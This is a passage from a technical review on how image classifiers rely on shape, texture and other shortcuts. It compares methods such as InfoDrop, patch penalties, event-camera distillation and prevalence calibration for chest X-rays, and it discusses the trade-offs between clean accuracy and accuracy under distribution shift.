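| Patches, $\alpha = 2$ | 79.35% | 45.13% | 31.76% | 34.78% |
| Patches, $\alpha = 3$ | 75.58% | 44.45% | 34.03% | 36.89% |

Pure texture made little difference. Patches helped more, perhaps because they vary each time and can include small parts such as an ear or a paw, so the network also has to represent more than those parts. A stronger penalty further improved accuracy on sketches and renditions but reduced accuracy on clean images.

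Training with patches also made the network's representations of photographs less similar to those of the texture pictures. With the stronger penalty, the average similarity fell from 0.41 to 0.19, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. A network could in principle satisfy the penalty by detecting the straight seams between tiles, but the texture pictures have no such seams, so the network must have learned something more general.

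Ge and colleagues also found that texture matters more for fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, while shape is more useful for sketches. They recommend adapting the balance of texture and shape to the task.

### Learning shape first

Emphasising shape may be more useful early in training than throughout. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, took this idea from how human vision develops. They grouped object silhouettes by similarity and trained a ResNet-18 to give each photograph a representation similar to that of its group's average silhouette. They combined this objective with the usual contrastive loss.

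On 100 ImageNet classes, training with silhouettes reached 70.2% clean accuracy after 100 passes through the data, compared with 61.7% for ordinary contrastive training. After 400 passes, it reached only 71.8%, while ordinary training reached 77.0%. Using silhouettes for the first 100 passes and ordinary contrastive training for the next 300 gave 78.0%. Li and colleagues also report better robustness, but these figures mainly show that silhouettes help early in training but limit accuracy later, because objects of different classes can have similar outlines.

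### Higher shape bias, same need for arrangement

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, emphasised outlines with an event camera instead of image editing. This type of camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so when it moves, the edges of objects produce a signal and plain surfaces produce almost none. They used an existing version of ImageNet, recorded by pointing such a camera at the photographs on a monitor.

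They took a ResNet-34 trained on these recordings as a teacher for a second ResNet-34, the student, which receives ordinary photographs. This technique is called knowledge distillation. The student learns from the true labels and also from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every class:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}).$$

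The temperature $T$ spreads the probabilities over more classes, so the student also learns which classes the teacher finds similar. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $T = 3$, the labels have a weight of 0.8 and the teacher has a weight of 1.8.

The table compares this student with other ResNet-34s. One of them learned in the same way from a teacher trained on edge maps.

| Training | Clean | Shape bias | ImageNet-Sketch |
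|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 21.2% | 23.7% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Original and repainted photographs | 72.2% | 42.8% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 66.0% | 57.2% | 21.3% |

The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias and the lowest accuracy on sketches. The two networks with special teachers did almost equally well on sketches, though their shape biases differed by more than ten points. Shape bias, the preference for shape over texture on cue-conflict pictures, is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network can recognise an object from its shape alone.

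The event-camera student was more robust than the ordinary network to only some distribution shifts, including JPEG compression, fog and changes of hue. Random noise confined to the highest frequencies lowered its accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 29.6 for the ordinary network. But it did no better on ordinary noise, which affects all frequencies, and it could do worse on severe blur or pixelation, which damage the edges it uses.

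As patches were shuffled on finer and finer grids, the event-camera student lost accuracy faster than the ordinary network, and the same happened with four other network designs. When Kihara and colleagues repeated the training with a stronger recipe, the ordinary network kept 71% of its accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid and the student kept 53%. The network trained on repainted photographs behaved much like the ordinary one, despite its higher shape bias. This fits Doshi and colleagues' results with visual anagrams, where raising shape bias in the same way barely improved networks' ability to recognise how parts were arranged.

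The student's losses are harder to interpret because shuffling creates artificial edges, and a network that depends on edges may be especially sensitive to them. Kihara and colleagues didn't control for this, so they can't tell how much of the loss comes from disrupting the image's arrangement.

The result for repainted photographs also conflicts with earlier experiments by Mummadi and colleagues. When pictures that all their networks had labelled correctly were cut into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffled, an ordinary network was 67% accurate and one trained on repainted photographs was 38% accurate. With 200 classes, the figures were 46% and 18%. Mummadi and colleagues trained on repainted photographs alone at first and later froze the first layer, while Kihara and colleagues mixed repainted and ordinary photographs from the start. Kihara and colleagues also blanked out random rectangles, which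 may prepare a network for shuffled images. Training on repainted photographs can therefore make a network more sensitive to shuffling under one recipe and leave its sensitivity unchanged under another, even though it raises shape bias under both.

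## What does it cost in accuracy on different vision tasks?

Many networks that researchers pushed to rely more on shape became less accurate on ordinary photographs. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how much accuracy the network gains on altered images and how often such images will occur in use.

### The break-even point

In the tortoise example, switching from the background to body shape loses 5 points of clean accuracy (from 95% to 90%) and gains 40 points of shifted accuracy (from 50% to 90%). If a share $q$ of the photographs comes from the new source, the background classifier's overall accuracy is

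$$0.95(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.95 - 0.45q.$$

This falls below 0.90 once $q$ exceeds $5/45$, so dropping the background pays when more than about one photograph in nine comes from the new source. In general, a change that loses $c$ points on the old source and gains $g$ points on the new one pays when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on the new source did twice as much harm, the threshold would fall from one in nine to one in 17.

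The threshold also depends on how reliable the background is in the new source.

| Background right in the new source | Change in shifted accuracy from dropping it | Share of new photographs at which dropping it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +80 points | Above 6% |
| 50% | +40 points | Above 11% |
| 80% | +10 points | Above 33% |
| 90% | 0 | Never |
| 95% | −5 points | Never |

In the last row, the background is as reliable in the new source as in the old one, so it isn't a shortcut, and dropping it lowers accuracy by 5 points in both. The canopy in a satellite photograph of a forest is probably such a cue. A method that suppresses local features treats all five cases alike, because the training photographs are the same in each.

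### Measured losses on clean images

InfoDrop and the Texture-Penalized Prototype Network each lowered clean accuracy by less than one point in tests by Shi and colleagues and Anilkumar Girija and colleagues. In the table's PACS rows, the training and test pictures share a style.

| Method and images | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDrop, CIFAR-10 | 94.57% | 94.08% | −0.49 |
| InfoDrop, Caltech-256 | 82.98% | 83.14% | +0.16 |
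| InfoDrop, PACS photographs | 99.88% | 99.82% | −0.06 |
| InfoDrop, PACS paintings | 96.46% | 96.66% | +0.20 |
| InfoDrop, PACS cartoons | 99.53% | 99.57% | +0.04 |
| InfoDrop, PACS sketches | 99.47% | 99.62% | +0.15 |
| Prototype network, ten ImageNet classes | 99.06% | 98.16% | −0.90 |
| Patch penalty, CIFAR-10 | About 92% | No exact figure | Small |

Wang and colleagues show the patch penalty's effect on accuracy only in a chart. Clean accuracy fluctuates when the penalty begins after 250 passes through the data, then stays close to its earlier level.

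Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 86.62%, while accuracy under a strong attack rose from almost zero to 42.05%. By the formula above, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than about 16% of the images.

The small losses in the table come from easy tasks. On the prototype network's test set of 1,600 photographs, the ResNet-50 made 15 errors and the prototype network made about 29, so a drop of 0.9 points in accuracy nearly doubled the number of errors. The prototype network labelled 30% of the cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, by shape, compared with 19% for the ResNet-50. If the shape label counts as correct, the prototype network is more accurate overall when such pictures make up more than about 8% of its inputs, but they are rare in real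 photographs.

With ten broad classes, any one of several cues is often enough, so losing one does little harm. A network can recognise an aeroplane by its wings or by the sky around it. With a thousand classes, fewer cues are redundant, and smoothing away texture hurt Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 more with 1,000 classes than with 16. Kihara and colleagues' event-camera training lowered accuracy on the full ImageNet by more than four points.

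A small loss can also mean that the network still uses the shortcut. In the tortoise example, a classifier that stops using the background loses 5 points of clean accuracy unless it also gets better at recognising body shape, so a method that loses no accuracy on those photographs has probably left the background in use. Losses were larger in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tested invariant risk minimisation on text, using three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. Across the nine combinations, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, accuracy was 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than with ordinary training.

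### How much reliance on shape is best?

Shi and colleagues trained networks on the photographs in PACS, varying InfoDrop's temperature to make the networks depend on shape to different degrees. They measured this dependence by the error rate on pictures shuffled in a 3-by-3 grid. As dependence on shape increased, accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sketches first rose and then fell, peaking at a different point for each style.

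One possible reason is that a mild filter removes mostly unreliable detail, while a stronger one also removes useful detail. For example, one of the seven classes in PACS is giraffes, whose coat pattern is useful in paintings and photographs but less useful in sketches that show only outlines. The best amount of filtering should therefore be different for sketches than for paintings or photographs.

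The shuffling error is an imperfect measure of reliance on shape, because a network that is generally worse at recognising photographs also makes more errors on shuffled ones. The right-hand end of the curve may therefore partly reflect damage from too much filtering.

InfoDrop's accuracy on the one-example bird test had a similar peak. It was 36.33% at a temperature of 0.1, 37.50% at 0.5, 37.89% at 1 and 36.21% at 3. The temperature chosen for PACS varied a hundredfold with the type of training picture, from 0.01 for paintings or cartoons to 0.03 for photographs and 1 for sketches.

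A developer who doesn't know what the new images will look like can't directly find the setting that gives the highest accuracy on them. Shi and colleagues chose their settings using held-out pictures from the training styles. Networks with and without InfoDrop scored between 96% and 100% on pictures in their own training style, so these scores give little basis for choosing between settings.

### When clean and shifted accuracy rise together

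Tuning on clean images works only if clean accuracy is a good guide to shifted accuracy. It often is, according to Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on images from its own source and from a changed one. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the models for most tasks fell close to a rising straight line:

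$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean}), \qquad b > 0,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Task and change | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
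| Pose of rendered objects, new lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models were usually less accurate on shifted data than on clean data, but the models that did best on one generally did best on the other. On CIFAR-10, training for longer or on more images changed both accuracies but kept them on the same linear trend.

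Tissue slides from a new hospital were the clearest exception. The task is to detect tumours in small patches of tissue, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides. Models with a clean accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Strong alterations to the training images narrowed the spread but didn't remove it.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same slides more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found that shifted accuracy could fall as clean accuracy rose. They took ten networks that differed only in their random training seed, froze all but the final layer, and retrained that layer 100 times per network, with each run lasting one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised clean accuracy and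 lowered shifted accuracy.

These changes in clean accuracy were small, and some were visible only in enlarged plots. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 final layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features. For final layers $g_i$ and $g_j$ and frozen features $h$, the penalty was

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h),$$

which is large when two layers respond to changes in the features in the same way. Shifted accuracy now rose with clean accuracy up to a point and then fell. The shape is like that of InfoDrop's curves, although here only the final layer's use of fixed features changed.

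The tortoise example can produce both the rising and the falling pattern. Suppose a classifier follows the background in a share $w$ of the photographs where the two cues disagree, and body shape in the rest. Then

$$\text{clean} = 0.90 + 0.05w, \qquad \text{shifted} = 0.90 - 0.40w.$$

Among classifiers that differ only in $w$, shifted accuracy falls by eight points for each point gained in clean accuracy. If $w$ is instead fixed at 0.5 and the classifiers differ in how accurately they read body shape, raising that accuracy from 90% to 95% lifts clean accuracy from 92.5% to 95% and shifted accuracy from 70% to 72.5%. Shifted accuracy will therefore rise with clean accuracy across models that differ mainly in skill, and fall across models that differ mainly in which cue they follow.

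This may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large transformers, which differ greatly in performance. Teney and colleagues fixed the features and varied how the last layer used them. When Teney and colleagues plotted only ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the downward trends disappeared.

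For the line to fall, the shortcut must also become less reliable than the core feature. In the example, the background's reliability has to drop from 95% to below 90%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that the shortcut's link to the label must reverse or weaken enough after the shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks show a rising line because they don't include such a change. If so, a rising line on those benchmarks isn't evidence that shortcuts are harmless. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a compatible theoretical result, that relying on a shortcut can lower the error on data from the training source but not on data where the shortcut and the core feature vary independently.

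A single average can hide the problem as well. Suppose the background misleads in only 10% of the new tortoise photographs. The background and shape classifiers then both score 90%, although the background classifier gets all the misleading ones wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of changed images on which accuracy no longer rises with accuracy on the original images, and found some. Such a search can find some groups by chance, but the images within each group were similar in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another,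 even though their average accuracy there was high.

Choosing the model with the best clean accuracy can therefore mean discarding the one that would work best on shifted data. Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on shifted data fell as clean accuracy rose, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, the point in training with the best clean accuracy often didn't have the best shifted accuracy, and the same trade-off appeared between training methods.

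### Objects, medical scans and satellite images

The cost of suppressing local features should also depend on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields, then shuffled patches, smoothed texture or removed colour. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled each accuracy $a$ as

$$\frac{a - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{chance}}},$$

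so that guessing scores 0 and performance on unaltered images scores 1.

| Images | Patches shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, animals and flowers | Largest loss | Very small loss | Small loss |
| Medical | Smaller loss than for objects | Moderate loss for tissue and blood cells, little for retinas and skin | Large loss for most, none for X-rays |
| Satellite and aerial | Smaller loss than for objects | Large loss in all five datasets | Noticeable loss |

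The researchers pretrained the object classifiers on ImageNet but trained those for the other two fields from scratch. This difference doesn't explain the contrast, because object classifiers trained from scratch depended on local shape even more. When the researchers left only one kind of information in the object photographs, networks did best with shape, worse with texture, and very badly with colour.

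These tests use clean images to measure what a network relies on, so they show what a method might take away but not whether the network would do better without it. On satellite images, losing texture would probably lower accuracy a lot. Burgert and colleagues suggest that many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by repeating patterns rather than by an outline. InfoDrop in particular would drop the units that respond to such patterns. However, InfoDrop, the patch penalty and the prototype network were originally tested on digits, drawings, and pictures of objects and animals, so their effect on accuracy for satellite images is an open question.

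Colour in tissue slides helps to identify the tissue, but it also varies with the stain, which accounts for much of the difference between hospitals. A network that didn't use colour might do better at a new hospital and worse at the one that supplied its training slides. Altering the colours during training may be a better compromise than removing them, since the network can still use colour contrasts between neighbouring cells.

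Pushing classifiers towards shape may do harm in dermoscopy, the examination of magnified images of skin. Lucieri and colleagues warned in a 2022 paper, which Burgert and colleagues cite, that medical classifiers need several kinds of cue in combination and that favouring shape may be counterproductive. In Burgert and colleagues' own tests on skin images, smoothing the texture did little harm, so the danger may come less from weakening fine patterns than from the loss of colour that often accompanies it. InfoDrop at low temperatures removes mainly plain coloured surfaces, and the patch penalty discourages any colour that helps to predict the diagnosis.

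Remedies that don't target local features can also reduce accuracy on these images. Li and colleagues compared their generative classifier with three such methods. Learning from Failure uses a deliberately biased network to pick out images for a second network to concentrate on. Just Train Twice has the second network concentrate on images that the first got wrong. The third method samples every class equally often. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training.

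| Method | Tissue: clean | Tissue: shifted | Satellite: clean | Satellite: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | −4.7 | −12.0 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Just Train Twice | −7.1 | −12.5 | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 0 | 0 | −11.8 | −1.4 |

On tissue slides, the first two methods lost accuracy on both sources. Both rely on the difficult images being the ones where a shortcut fails. In tissue, difficult images may instead be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and giving those extra weight does little to help a network learn. Li and colleagues also chose all settings by clean accuracy, which may have disadvantaged methods that need different settings to perform best at a new hospital.

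### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that removes the trapped air. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. It then misses patients who haven't been treated yet. Suppressing local features is an unattractive remedy, because the collapse itself may show only as a thin line near the edge of the lung.

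Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected the network's scores without changing its representation. In their training data, drains appeared in 75% of the scans with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without. If the two diagnoses are equally common, then judging by the drain alone, a scan with a drain has a 75% chance of showing a pneumothorax and a scan without one has a 25% chance. An ordinary network builds these prior probabilities into its scores.

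The correction gives both groups the same starting point. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group $g$ that has the disease, and $\pi^*$ the common share chosen for all groups. The correction turns a score $r$ into a new score $r'$ by rescaling its odds:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\cdot\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}.$$

With $\pi^* = 0.5$, this divides the odds of disease by three for a scan with a drain and multiplies them by three for a scan without one. A score of 0.75 based only on the presence of a drain becomes 0.5, and so does a score of 0.25 based only on its absence. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on held-out scans, giving the two diagnoses equal weight. The order of scans within each group stays the same, and only comparisons between groups change.

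They tested the network on two sets of scans. In the aligned set, the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and the others did not. In the misaligned set, it was the other way round. The table gives the probability that the network scores a random patient with a pneumothorax above a random patient without one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
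|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.568 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.893 |

The DenseNet's score of 0.23 on the misaligned set was far below chance, so it was relying more on the drain than on the lungs. After the correction, it scored 0.73 on both sets without retraining. The network must already have contained information about the disease, but the shortcut had outweighed it. This agrees with Teney and colleagues' tissue experiment, where different final layers using the same features had very different accuracies on shifted data.

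For MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, two large medical image encoders pretrained on other data, the misaligned score ended up well above the aligned one. This suggests that the correction went too far and began to favour scans without a drain.

The DenseNet's original figure of 0.995 measures how well it detected drains as much as how well it detected disease, so the fall to 0.73 is less severe than it looks. It would still be a real loss at a hospital where drains and disease remained closely linked and the aim was only to label scans correctly. For finding untreated patients, 0.73 is closer to what the network can do.

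The test set for these figures had only 100 scans, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so a score of 0.73 has a sampling error of about 0.07. The improvement on the misaligned scans is much larger than this error. A more serious limit is that someone has to record whether each new patient has a drain, or a second network has to detect it. The method also can't correct for a shortcut that nobody has identified.

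### Learning new classes from a few examples

Few-shot classification tests whether a network can recognise classes absent from its training after seeing one or five examples of each. The network can learn little from so few examples about which details matter for the new classes, so it depends heavily on the features it already has. Shi and colleagues added InfoDrop to ProtoNet, which assigns an image to the class whose examples are closest on average. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without and then with InfoDrop. Every test had five new classes, so guessing would score 20%.

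| Training and test images | Examples per class | Training images unaltered | Training images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, other birds | 5 | 67.13% → 70.94% | 77.64% → 78.18% |
| Birds, other birds | 1 | 51.62% → 52.40% | 58.83% → 59.06% |
| ImageNet, other ImageNet classes | 5 | 63.84% → 66.85% | 66.85% → 67.25% |
| ImageNet, other ImageNet classes | 1 | 47.96% → 49.61% | 47.17% → 50.09% |
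| ImageNet, birds | 5 | 52.71% → 55.06% | 54.62% → 55.09% |
| ImageNet, birds | 1 | 39.36% → 37.11% | 35.24% → 37.50% |

InfoDrop helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In five-example tests, applying random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images removed most of its advantage, which fell from an average of 3.1 points to 0.5. These simple changes may therefore provide much of the same benefit.

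Shi and colleagues noticed that InfoDrop helped more with five examples than with one. They suggest that shape is robust but distinguishes classes less sharply than texture, so a network needs more examples to use it. If they are right, relying on shape has a drawback that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. But the pattern holds only when the training images are unaltered. With altered images, the average gain was 1.8 points for one example and 0.5 for five.

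The last row also weakens an earlier piece of evidence for InfoDrop. The comparison in which it beat ordinary dropout used altered training images. Without the alterations, the plain network scored 39.36%, better than any version with InfoDrop. In that test, InfoDrop may have mainly offset harm from the alterations.

InfoDrop's gains ranged from 0.07 to 3.87 points with two other few-shot methods on the bird dataset. Several of the smaller gains are within the reported margins of error.

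### Tasks that need more than one label

In Miller and colleagues' pose-estimation test, models estimated the orientation of a rendered object. Models that did better on ordinary renderings also did better when the lighting and texture changed. Texture may have been less of a shortcut in this task because an object's texture doesn't by itself show which way the object is facing.

For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a trade-off like the one in the tortoise example. The researchers retrained Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-vl-7b-instruct with an increasing share of pictures chosen to defeat common shortcuts. Both models did better on pictures with kinds of shortcuts that weren't in this training, but worse on pictures without a misleading cue. The paper suggests that the models had relied on shortcuts for their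 high scores on those pictures.

In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and in detection it draws a box around each object. Both tasks require precise positions, so a method's effect on classification accuracy may not carry over to them. InfoDrop keeps edges, which could help a segmentation network find the boundary of a lawn. But it drops most of the interior, and the network still has to label those pixels as grass. Losing the interior of a large object might affect a detector less, but a distant animal may occupy only one or two patches, which leaves the detector very little global structure to use.
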